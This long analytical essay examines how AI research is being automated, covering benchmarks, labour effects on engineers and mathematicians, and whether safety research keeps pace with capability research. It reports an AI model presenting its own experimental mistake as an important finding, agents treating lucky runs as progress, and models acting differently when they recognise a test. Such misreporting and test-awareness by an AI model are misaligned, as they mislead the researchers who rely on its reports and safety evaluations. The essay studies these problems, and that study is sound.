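The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the original. For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After about forty comments from Ho in two rounds, the draft still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied the main text to one of them but made up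 the footnotes.

Ho gave AI an even chance of rebuilding the website by about late 2027, copying the article by mid-2028 and writing one around the end of 2028. He finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but expects AI to take longer to learn to write one. One reason is that good writing is hard to score. The other is that AI companies have more financial incentive to work on coding. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. By that rough measure, software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as writers.

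Epoch AI later built a larger test from work its staff do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the test's standards on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. At 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

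The remaining 35% may also be the hardest part. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person would have to understand the experiment to notice the mistake, so checking the work could take almost as much skill as doing it.

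The average also excludes a simple chart-making task, which Epoch AI removed because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate this step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of automation than the average.

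### Research papers written by AI

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know which papers came from AI. One of the three passed the first round of review, and the company then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

This showed that an AI system could produce a paper that reviewers found acceptable, but the standard was low, since the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. If reviewers judged each paper independently, three average submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³).

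Stricter venues don't completely solve the problem. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that developers can submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

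Kirgis and colleagues, including Arvind Narayanan, therefore tried a different method, using research questions from two papers that the human authors had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle reliably. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full internet access. The human authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

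Both of the agents' papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 and the other with a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent failed to build a detector and concluded that no detector of that kind could work, which one of the human authors called a "huge leap".

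The agents consulted an AI reviewer over about fifteen rounds. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days and still produced nothing new.

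Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their results. They dropped claims their experiments didn't support and reported negative findings. This may be because they had no single score to raise, though the models and instructions were also different.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team surveyed twelve colleagues in advance, who gave a median 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. The agents' engineering was more surprising, since 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

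Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have reduced Fable 5's performance in InnovationEval, unless Epoch AI had special access.

### Tests with a clear score

Agents do far better in machine-learning contests. MLE-Bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set of data. An agent wins a medal if its score would have placed it high enough among the human contestants. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents that won medals in 82% of the contests in a smaller version of the test. The team had one chip and 24 hours for each contest. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding agent won medals in about 68%.

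One contest required a model that detects insults in text. The agents changed and tested their model 74 times in 23 hours. Their score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.903 to 0.982. A person could have made the same kind of changes but probably couldn't have completed 74 rounds in a day.

The same system scored 34% on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research from scratch. Papers often leave out details, and an agent may need hours of experiments to discover that it has misunderstood the paper. But the gap between 82% and 34% overstates the difference in ability, because PaperBench is also hard for people. In an earlier comparison, researchers with strong PhDs in machine learning scored 41% in 48 hours.

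Agents can also beat experts at designing experiments when the goal is clear. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code in every run. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on one chip, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

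Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salaries. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, so the recent acceleration is mainly in how quickly they reach a good result.

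Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Agents in InnovationEval had a more severe form of the same problem and treated lucky runs as progress.

### Scores and inventions

InnovationEval also had a clear score, so a clear score can't be the whole explanation. Its agents could measure whether a technique beat the existing method, but they couldn't find a good enough technique. *MLS-Bench* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its 140 tasks require agents to improve one part of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement also works in other settings. Agents are still far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they find it easier to tune methods than to invent new ones.

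| Test | Clear score? | New method needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench Lite | Yes | No | Medals in 82% of contests |
| TasteVal | Yes | No | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the experts |
| TasteVal with the score hidden | No | No | Efficiency fell by about half |
| *MLS-Bench* | Yes | Yes | Well short of reliably beating human methods |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Yes | 15% of the human gain |
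| Kirgis and colleagues' test | No | Yes | Both papers rejected |

In the version of TasteVal with a hidden score, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a score existed but not how it worked. On the four tasks they changed, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The human experts could see the score, and they might have done just as badly without it. So the evidence that agents need a clear score more than people do is weaker than it first appears.

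In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a truly new component. It also found none among the human experts' solutions, of which about 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known one, and 8% changed part of one. Much useful AI research may not need a breakthrough, and forty hours on one chip may not be enough to produce one.

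These tests suggest that AI research is being automated in roughly the order that OpenAI's internal records show, with engineering first, then experiments with known methods, and new methods and research judgement much later. AI developers know all of these activities well and have reasons to automate them all, so familiarity explains little about the order within AI research. The nature of the work explains it better, especially how easily developers can create practice problems for each activity.

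METR found a similar gap in November 2026, as part of a wider update on AI's research abilities (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly at tasks that a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

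How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much the leading companies rely on open-ended research versus improving measurable results. If Jack Clark is right that most progress comes from methodical engineering, agents could greatly speed up AI progress even if conferences still reject their papers.

Better AI reviewers might also turn open-ended research into something closer to a scored task. The reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' test found real faults, so developers might be able to use a similar one to reward good research during training. But both papers in the test were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. Agents trained to score well with such a reviewer could also learn to write persuasive papers with nothing new in them.

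### Comparisons with other sciences

None of these tests can show whether AI research is ahead of chemistry or biology in automation, because their tasks are all in AI or closely related work. No published test appears to compare the same agents on comparable projects in AI research and another science, graded in the same way.

The closest match to the study by Kirgis and colleagues is a 2026 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which they cite. In it, AI systems produced full papers in the natural sciences, and experts compared them with papers by people. But the human papers were already published, so the systems might have had access to their findings. The experts hadn't written the human papers, and the systems were specialised for science, whereas Kirgis and colleagues used general-purpose agents. Any difference between the two studies' results could come from any of these choices.

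Software is a better comparison. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app without human help. This suggests that agents can complete a software project before they can complete an AI research project. The standards were different, though, because a NeurIPS paper has to add something new and an app can be useful without doing so.

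To rank the sciences fairly, evaluators could give the same agents unpublished questions from several fields and have the original authors grade the answers. In chemistry, the agents would also need a laboratory. If the evaluators supplied finished measurements instead, they would test only the digital part of chemistry, and AI might look much closer to automating the field than it is.

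## What researchers and engineers risk by automating their own jobs

AI engineers and mathematicians both use AI heavily in their own work, and many in both groups worry about where it will lead. This evidence shows a smaller difference between AI developers and people in other fields than the argument that developers automate their own work first depends on. For that argument to hold, developers must accept the risk to their skills while people in other fields hold back from automating theirs.

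### Four separate risks

Researchers who automate part of their job could lose the job, keep it but lose pay or status, lose skills, or make it harder for newcomers to enter the field. These risks don't always occur together. For example, a tenured professor could keep a salary long after theorem proving stopped earning much respect.

Forecasts of job losses vary even within one company. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasts this with the company's research, which found that workers in 49% of jobs could use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks, which would not necessarily eliminate those jobs.

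Pay could rise or fall. According to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), AI could raise the value of expertise that only a few people hold, or it could let more people with suitable training do work that used to be exclusive. The second outcome would help the newcomers but could reduce the pay of people who spent ten years acquiring the expertise.

Employers can eliminate entry-level jobs without dismissing anyone if they stop hiring beginners. A senior engineer who automates routine coding therefore creates a risk mostly for people who haven't been hired yet.

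### Why people automate their own jobs anyway

Automating a task makes the person who does it more productive straight away, while one person's choice has almost no effect on whether AI eventually replaces the whole profession. Someone who cares only about their own income would automate if

G > D / n

Here *G* is what a worker gains by automating, *D* is what each worker can expect to lose if everyone automates, and *n* is the number of people whose choices contribute equally to that loss.

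Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and each can gain $20,000 by automating part of their work. If they all do it, each faces an extra 30% chance of losing a job, at a cost of $400,000 in future earnings. *D* is then 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000, but one person's share of the responsibility is only $12. Automating is an easy choice for each of them, and together they end up $100,000 worse off per person than if nobody had done it. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any benefit to the public.)

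Staff at AI companies often own shares in their employer. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares, and automating research makes the company 10% more valuable:

| If everyone automates | Researcher without shares | Employee with $2 million in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from own automation | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |
| Expected loss from displacement | −$120,000 | −$120,000 |
| Rise in the value of shares | 0 | +$200,000 |
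| Total | −$100,000 | +$100,000 |

The shares affect what this employee wants everyone else to do much more than whether the employee automates a particular task, since one person can't do much to the share price and the $20,000 was already reason enough. An agreement to stop would benefit researchers without shares and employees with less than $1 million in shares, but colleagues with more would lose from it.

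Money doesn't explain everything, though. Some of the AI company employees who asked the US government to help pace automated AI development were cofounders, who probably own a lot of shares. Their request also fits the example, because an employee who slows down alone achieves almost nothing.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence about AI developers. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

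In the interviews, staff described all four risks. One felt they were "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another, who had been programming for 25 years, said feeling competent at it was a core part of their job satisfaction. Senior engineers noticed that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude, which often answered them better.

The worry about losing skills was partly about safety, because engineers need to be good at coding to notice Claude's mistakes, but they get less practice if Claude does the coding. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". Some staff solve problems without Claude to keep up their skills. Others weren't concerned, and one said they were losing skills they no longer needed and could relearn.

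These AI developers did automate their own work despite the risk, which fits the essay's premise. But the study doesn't show how many of them were afraid, because Anthropic reported their fears as quotations. Anthropic also asked for respondents' names in the first question of its *Claude at Work Survey*, which gave anyone with serious doubts a reason to play them down.

The risk may also have seemed distant, since more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. Nine months later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The results Anthropic published from its March 2026 staff survey were about productivity, so they don't show whether attitudes changed as the models improved.

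### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians are a good comparison because AI has also advanced quickly in their field, but few of them are likely to own shares in an AI company. In October 2026, three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

A survey asked young mathematicians whether their probability of continuing in academic mathematics had risen or fallen over "the last couple of months". It had fallen for 69.9%, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), and risen for 9%, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

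The 70% would include someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90%, so it doesn't mean that 70% will leave. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to. Participation was voluntary, so unhappy mathematicians may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came later still.

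The respondents had practical reasons to worry. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey, one respondent compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoc with $2,000 for a professor's use of AI. Howlett (2026) writes in *The summer AI ate math* that any one of the summer's big AI results would have been enough to earn a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

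Many young mathematicians use AI even though they dislike it. About 55% disliked using it for research and 31% liked it. Yet more than 60% of those who used it paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month. DeepTech attributes this mainly to the fear of falling behind. A student who gives up AI may lose a job to someone who uses it, and AI companies will keep improving their models anyway. Young mathematicians therefore seem to be in the same position as the researchers without shares, who each automate even though they might all prefer to stop.

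Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining proofs that AI has found. More than half of the respondents said they would leave mathematics if that were the only work left. Some doubted that anyone would fund this work for long, or suspected that AI could do it too. Mathematicians may also lose the training they would need for it. Some students said their supervisors often answered their questions by telling them to ask AI.

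Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia during the summer, many of whom were optimistic. They ranged from new graduate students to prominent professors, and a professor with tenure has much less to lose than a student.

### Which tasks workers want AI to take over

A larger survey of ordinary jobs, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), asked 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. After thinking about job security and enjoyment, each worker rated how much they wanted AI to do particular tasks from their own job, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, but 4 or more for only 7%.

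Workers were less keen to automate tasks when they feared losing their job (a correlation of −0.22) and when they enjoyed the work (−0.28). Both correlations are weak, but enjoyment mattered at least as much as fear. One Anthropic engineer similarly reported being less likely to use Claude for a task that excited them. Artists and designers were especially reluctant, wanting to automate only 17.1% of the tasks in their sector.

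When describing how they might use AI at work, 28% of respondents expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted AI's abilities and 23%, or about 6% of all respondents, feared being replaced. The true figure could be higher, since Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may hide their views because they worry about job security or surveillance.

Workers may also have underestimated the threat, as even AI experts did. In early 2025, the survey team asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Mathematicians and aerospace engineers were the only occupations that the experts mostly put in the highest category, where AI can't work without continuous human involvement. About a year later, AI began to solve famous mathematical problems.

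Workers' willingness to automate their jobs didn't determine where people used AI. The ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the Claude chatbot around the start of 2025, and startups were concentrated in software and business analysis. This weakens the idea that other fields lag because their workers are reluctant, since many eager workers were waiting too. In May 2026, Stanford's SALT Lab updated its *Future of Work with AI Agents* to announce JobBench, which tests AI agents on work that experts want to delegate. Developers could use it to find out where workers would welcome their models.

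### Research teams could grow before they shrink

Automating tasks doesn't always reduce the number of jobs. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgement and the other members carry out the work. AI makes the work cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but AI also does a larger share of it. The number of members is proportional to

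(1 − σ) / (1 − (1 − r)σ)^(1/(1 − β))

where σ is the share of tasks that AI does, *r* is the price of AI relative to a person, and β measures how much output rises when the laboratory does more work under the same leader.

Fourie's benchmark values are *r* = 0.1 and β = 0.6. The middle column below uses them for a laboratory that starts with ten members. In the model, the laboratory can spend more as it becomes more productive, so the last column shows the same laboratory with a fixed budget.

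| Share of tasks AI does | Members if the budget can grow | Members if the budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 22 | 9 |
| 80% | 48 | 7 |
| 93% | 65 | 4 |
| 99% | 25 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the budget can grow, the team keeps expanding until AI does about 93% of the tasks, then shrinks quickly. Researchers could see years of rising employment and reasonably conclude that automation was good for them, shortly before it began eliminating their jobs. If the budget is fixed, the team shrinks from the start. AI companies can attract investment when their research becomes more productive, but mathematics departments usually can't. Nearly 70% of the young mathematicians feared that money for their field was moving to private AI companies.

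In Fourie's model with the benchmark values, a team shrinks only if people have to do no more than 7.4% of the tasks. Fourie estimated this share for 30 fields by checking how many research abstracts involved physical work. Seven fields fell below the threshold, including number theory, theoretical computer science, statistics and political science. AI had the tenth lowest share, slightly above the threshold, so its teams would not shrink in the model. Physical work is only a rough stand-in for everything that requires a person, so these small differences mean little, but the estimates don't support the idea that AI research teams will shrink first.

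Fourie's median forecast is that teams in fully automatable fields will be largest in mid-2028, with a 90% range from mid-2027 to mid-2029. This assumes these fields eventually adopt AI for everything it can do. If adoption stops somewhere between 80% and 100% of that, there is only about a 50% chance that their teams ever start to shrink. The papers of 2,279 lead researchers showed no detectable effect of AI on team size by the end of 2025. Fourie expected this, because researchers took up coding agents in large numbers only around then.

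The model treats the leader's judgement as fixed. But if team members learn judgement by doing the work that AI takes over, a field could eventually run short of people able to lead.

### Whether other workers stall

There is little direct evidence that people outside AI withhold knowledge to protect their jobs. The clearest examples of secrecy come from mathematicians, some of whom now avoid talking about unfinished work and leave suggestions for future research out of their papers. One group told a visitor about a problem they had worked on for months, and the visitor agreed to work on it with them without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed them an AI-generated proof.

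This secrecy is a defence against other mathematicians, not AI companies, although it might also leave models with less training data. Not all mathematicians are secretive. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes a mathematician who made a discovery with AI and invited the people already working on the problem to write a joint paper. The article also describes a collaboration that refused to use AI on ethical grounds.

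Other mathematicians have openly opposed the companies. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). One of them was Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. More than 7,200 mathematicians added their names within days.

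The declaration didn't stop an Anthropic mathematician from releasing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later. AI companies don't need the consent of a whole profession if they can hire a few of its members. The number theorist Ken Ono, for example, left academia for the AI startup Axiom Math, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

Companies can also pay experts for individual pieces of work. Firms such as Mercor recruit scientists, doctors and lawyers to write problems for AI models and grade the answers. Epoch AI notes that hundreds of experts helped build GDPval, OpenAI's test of workplace tasks. Writing test questions may not feel like automating one's own job, and those who accept the work may be less worried than their colleagues. Developers need only a small minority of experts to accept, and an expert who refuses can usually expect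 someone else to take the work.

Under the decision rule, with *G* at $20,000 and *D* at $120,000, a selfish worker would hold out only if fewer than six people controlled the knowledge. That might be true of a rare laboratory technique, but not of organic chemistry or accounting. An employer with private records is in a much stronger position than any of its staff, because nobody else can sell those records. Slow progress in other fields may therefore be due more to companies protecting their data than to workers protecting their skills.

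### The first compilers

Programmers have automated their own work before. In the early 1950s they wrote programs in codes close to the machine's own, which was slow and error-prone. John Backus led the IBM team that created Fortran, a language that let people write something close to ordinary formulas. A program called a compiler then translated these into machine instructions.

Backus recalled in *Programming in America in the 1950s* that many programmers of the time saw themselves as a "priesthood" with skills too difficult for ordinary people. They welcomed tools that took over clerical work, but were hostile to plans to open programming to outsiders and doubted that a machine could write efficient programs. IBM released Fortran in 1957, and by Backus's account, a survey of 26 computing centres a year later found that more than half used it for most of their problems.

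Some programmers automated programming, and others resisted it. The resistance had little effect because the compiler produced efficient code and saved its users a lot of time. Programmers didn't lose their jobs, because cheaper programming made computers useful for many more things and the profession grew enormously.

This is only limited reassurance for programmers today, because a compiler needs a person to write the program, while an AI agent can start from a short description of what someone wants. The compiler also did reduce one skill. An engineer in Anthropic's study pointed out that most programmers lost their deep understanding of how computers handle memory once newer languages took care of it.

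### Narayanan's case against a single milestone

In July 2026 Arvind Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers in Seoul that nothing an AI company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put them all out of work. In the talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he reasoned that a new AI ability affects jobs only after slow steps such as building products and reorganising companies. He accepts that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern, but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

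Narayanan thinks AI researchers have to choose between two strategies. If AI will soon replace them, they should build wealth before their skills become worthless. If AI will make them more capable, as he believes, they should build skills that complement it, such as judgement. Someone who wrongly chose wealth would waste what may be the best time in history to learn these skills. Someone who made the opposite mistake could spend years on skills that AI then acquires. The advice therefore depends on Narayanan being right about AI, and isn't evidence that he is.

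The best argument against Narayanan's view comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to be "actually needed" to prove a theorem, Quanta Magazine reports. Most of the delays that Narayanan describes don't apply to mathematics, because mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they trust it, without a new product or a reorganised department.

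Narayanan is still literally right about jobs, because universities didn't dismiss their mathematicians that week. Universities need people to teach, and DeepTech expects that need to protect young mathematicians for a few years. But a skill can lose much of its value in a summer even if the job lasts for decades. A tenured professor can manage that loss, but it is a serious problem for a postdoc whose next job depends on proving new theorems.

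Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in MIT's mathematics department, argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI will change what mathematicians do without making them obsolete. They want departments to judge candidates more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and less by papers. This could give young mathematicians a way to show abilities that AI-written papers hide, but it wouldn't create more jobs for them.

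## Whether safety research is automated in step with capability research

Engineers who automate AI research accept a risk to their own jobs, but people outside the AI companies have no say in the risks of more capable AI. An employee with shares may gain enough to make the risk worthwhile, while most outsiders own none and could still lose a great deal.

The risk of losing control of AI systems depends partly on which kinds of AI research are automated first. Capability research makes AI systems more capable, while safety research makes them reliable, understood and correctable. If AI speeds up capability research long before it speeds up safety research, companies could build systems that nobody knows how to control. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make this more likely. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 ranked automating AI research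 among the most severe and urgent AI risks. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

Safety research could fall behind even if AI makes it faster. Suppose that, without AI's help, a dangerous capability would take ten years of research and the methods for controlling it would take five, so the methods would be ready five years early. Now suppose AI can take over 90% of capability research but only 50% of safety research, and does that work ten times faster. By the bottleneck formula, capability research becomes 5.3 times faster and safety research 1.8 times faster. The dangerous capability then arrives after 1.9 years, and the methods arrive after 2.75 years, about ten months too late.

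The numbers are invented, but they show that safety research doesn't have to speed up as much as capability research. In this example, the methods would be ready in time if AI could take over about 69% of safety research.

### Why capability research may get ahead

AI companies do both safety and capability research, often with the same models and code, so their familiarity with the work can't easily explain a gap in how quickly the two are automated. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that the gap comes mainly from differences in how easily people can check the results.

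Capability research has many automatically scored tests, such as SWE-Bench for coding. Automated researchers can use the scores to decide which changes to keep, and developers can use them as rewards in training.

Most safety research lacks scores like these. Developers want models that don't deceive people, don't seek power and accept correction, but these properties are hard to define, let alone measure. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Lermen cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A good safety score could therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it noticed the test. Google DeepMind researchers concluded in 2025 that models didn't yet show worrying levels of this kind of awareness, but models have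 improved a lot since.

Some safety questions are conceptual, so more experiments alone won't settle them. Researchers have to decide what it means for a system to be aligned (to have the goals its developers intend), and what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting orders.

The shortage of scores is more serious because AI can produce so much work. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time researchers could read only about 100 million words in that time. People can often judge a faster training method by running it, but to judge an argument that a model is safe, they may have to read it.

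Capability research could also pull further ahead over time because its results improve the researchers. Lermen uses a simple model in which AI's research ability *C* grows in proportion to itself:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, so *C* = *C*₀e^(*kt*)

Exponential growth in AI capabilities would leave less and less time to study each generation of models before the next. The equation for this growth assumes that AI can overcome slow experiments, limited data, scarce chips and a shortage of good ideas. Better models should also be better at safety research, so the equation alone doesn't show that safety research will fall further behind capability research.

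Lermen overstates one difference between the two kinds of research. He writes that models can't fake high performance, but the agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval reported lucky training runs as progress. The agents also failed to match a human discovery even with a clear score to aim for, so the parts of capability research that need new ideas could be slow to automate too.

### A ranking of safety fields

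Safety research ranges from testing models to writing mathematical theory. In an online forum post, someone moving into the field ranked ten kinds of safety work, starting with those AI seemed most likely to automate with little or no human involvement. The ranking uses two scores out of five, one for how easily people can check the results and one for how much AI companies stand to gain from automating the work.

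| Field | What researchers do | Feedback | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise AI that is more capable than they are | 3 | 5 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how models compute their answers | 5 | 4 |
| AI control | Limit the harm that a deceptive model could do | 3 | 4 |
| Model organisms | Train models with known flaws in order to study them | 4 | 2 |
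| Emergent misalignment | Study why narrow training can cause much broader bad behaviour | 3 | 3 |
| Evaluations | Design tests of models' abilities and behaviour | 2 | 4 |
| Technical governance | Build tools for enforcing rules, such as ways to track chips | 3 | 2 |
| Field building | Start organisations and communities | 1 | 2 |
| Value alignment | Work out which values AI should have | 1 | 2 |
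| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of systems with goals | 1 | 1 |

Mechanistic interpretability gets the highest total. If a researcher claims that a certain pattern of activity inside a model represents anger, a program can test this by strengthening the pattern and checking whether the model's answers become angrier. Such tests are fast and many can run at once, so they meet several of Wei's conditions for work that AI can learn easily. Companies also have a commercial reason to automate interpretability, because knowing what a model has learned helps them improve it. In the ranking, people are still expected to contribute most of the new methods. Lermen also makes a partial exception for interpretability because it has a benchmark for one popular technique, although that benchmark uses a small model.

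Companies have a strong incentive to automate the design of evaluations because models keep mastering the old tests, but feedback on new tests is poor. A developer can check a test of ability by trying it on models whose abilities are already known, but has no similar way to check a test of honesty. Designing a test also takes original thought. METR found that none of the tests its staff asked models to design were useful, which fits the low feedback score.

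Scalable oversight comes first despite its lower total because people need it before they can safely hand the other fields over to AI. But they may already need good oversight before they can trust AI to do research on oversight.

These scores are guesses by one person, who calls the exercise rough. One reader replied that the hardest parts of safety research to automate are also the most important. If that is true, AI could take over most of the fields in the table and still leave the main problem unsolved. The ranking does suggest a way to compare the two explanations of the order. If AI automates research on model organisms before evaluations, ease of checking probably matters more than the companies' incentives. The opposite order would suggest that incentives matter more.

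### Safety problems with clear scores

Two Anthropic projects in 2026 assigned AI systems safety problems that had a clear standard of success. The first was the April project, in which Claude agents proposed and ran all the experiments. Lermen describes the problem as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to train AI more capable than they are.

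Researchers usually measure success on this problem by how much of the gap between the two models a method closes:

gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*M* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weaker model's score, *S* is the stronger model's score after learning from the weaker one, and *M* is the stronger model's score if it learned from correct answers instead. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the method recovers half the gap between *W* and *M*. A program can calculate this in moments, so agents can try one idea after another, much as they would in capability research.

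However, the formula needs correct answers, which people might not have for problems that only a superhuman AI could solve. A method could score well on today's problems and fail on the ones it is meant for. People also wrote the scoring rules, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could decide what safe behaviour is.

The other project was a system for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards against misuse. In February 2026 the company set a goal of matching or beating the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company then built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Anthropic counted the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months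 early.

This is stronger evidence because people had attempted the same job, although Anthropic judged the result itself. People can confirm a weakness in a safeguard once AI has found it, but no number of failed attacks can prove that the safeguard has no weaknesses left. AI may therefore get better at finding safety problems well before it can establish that a system is safe.

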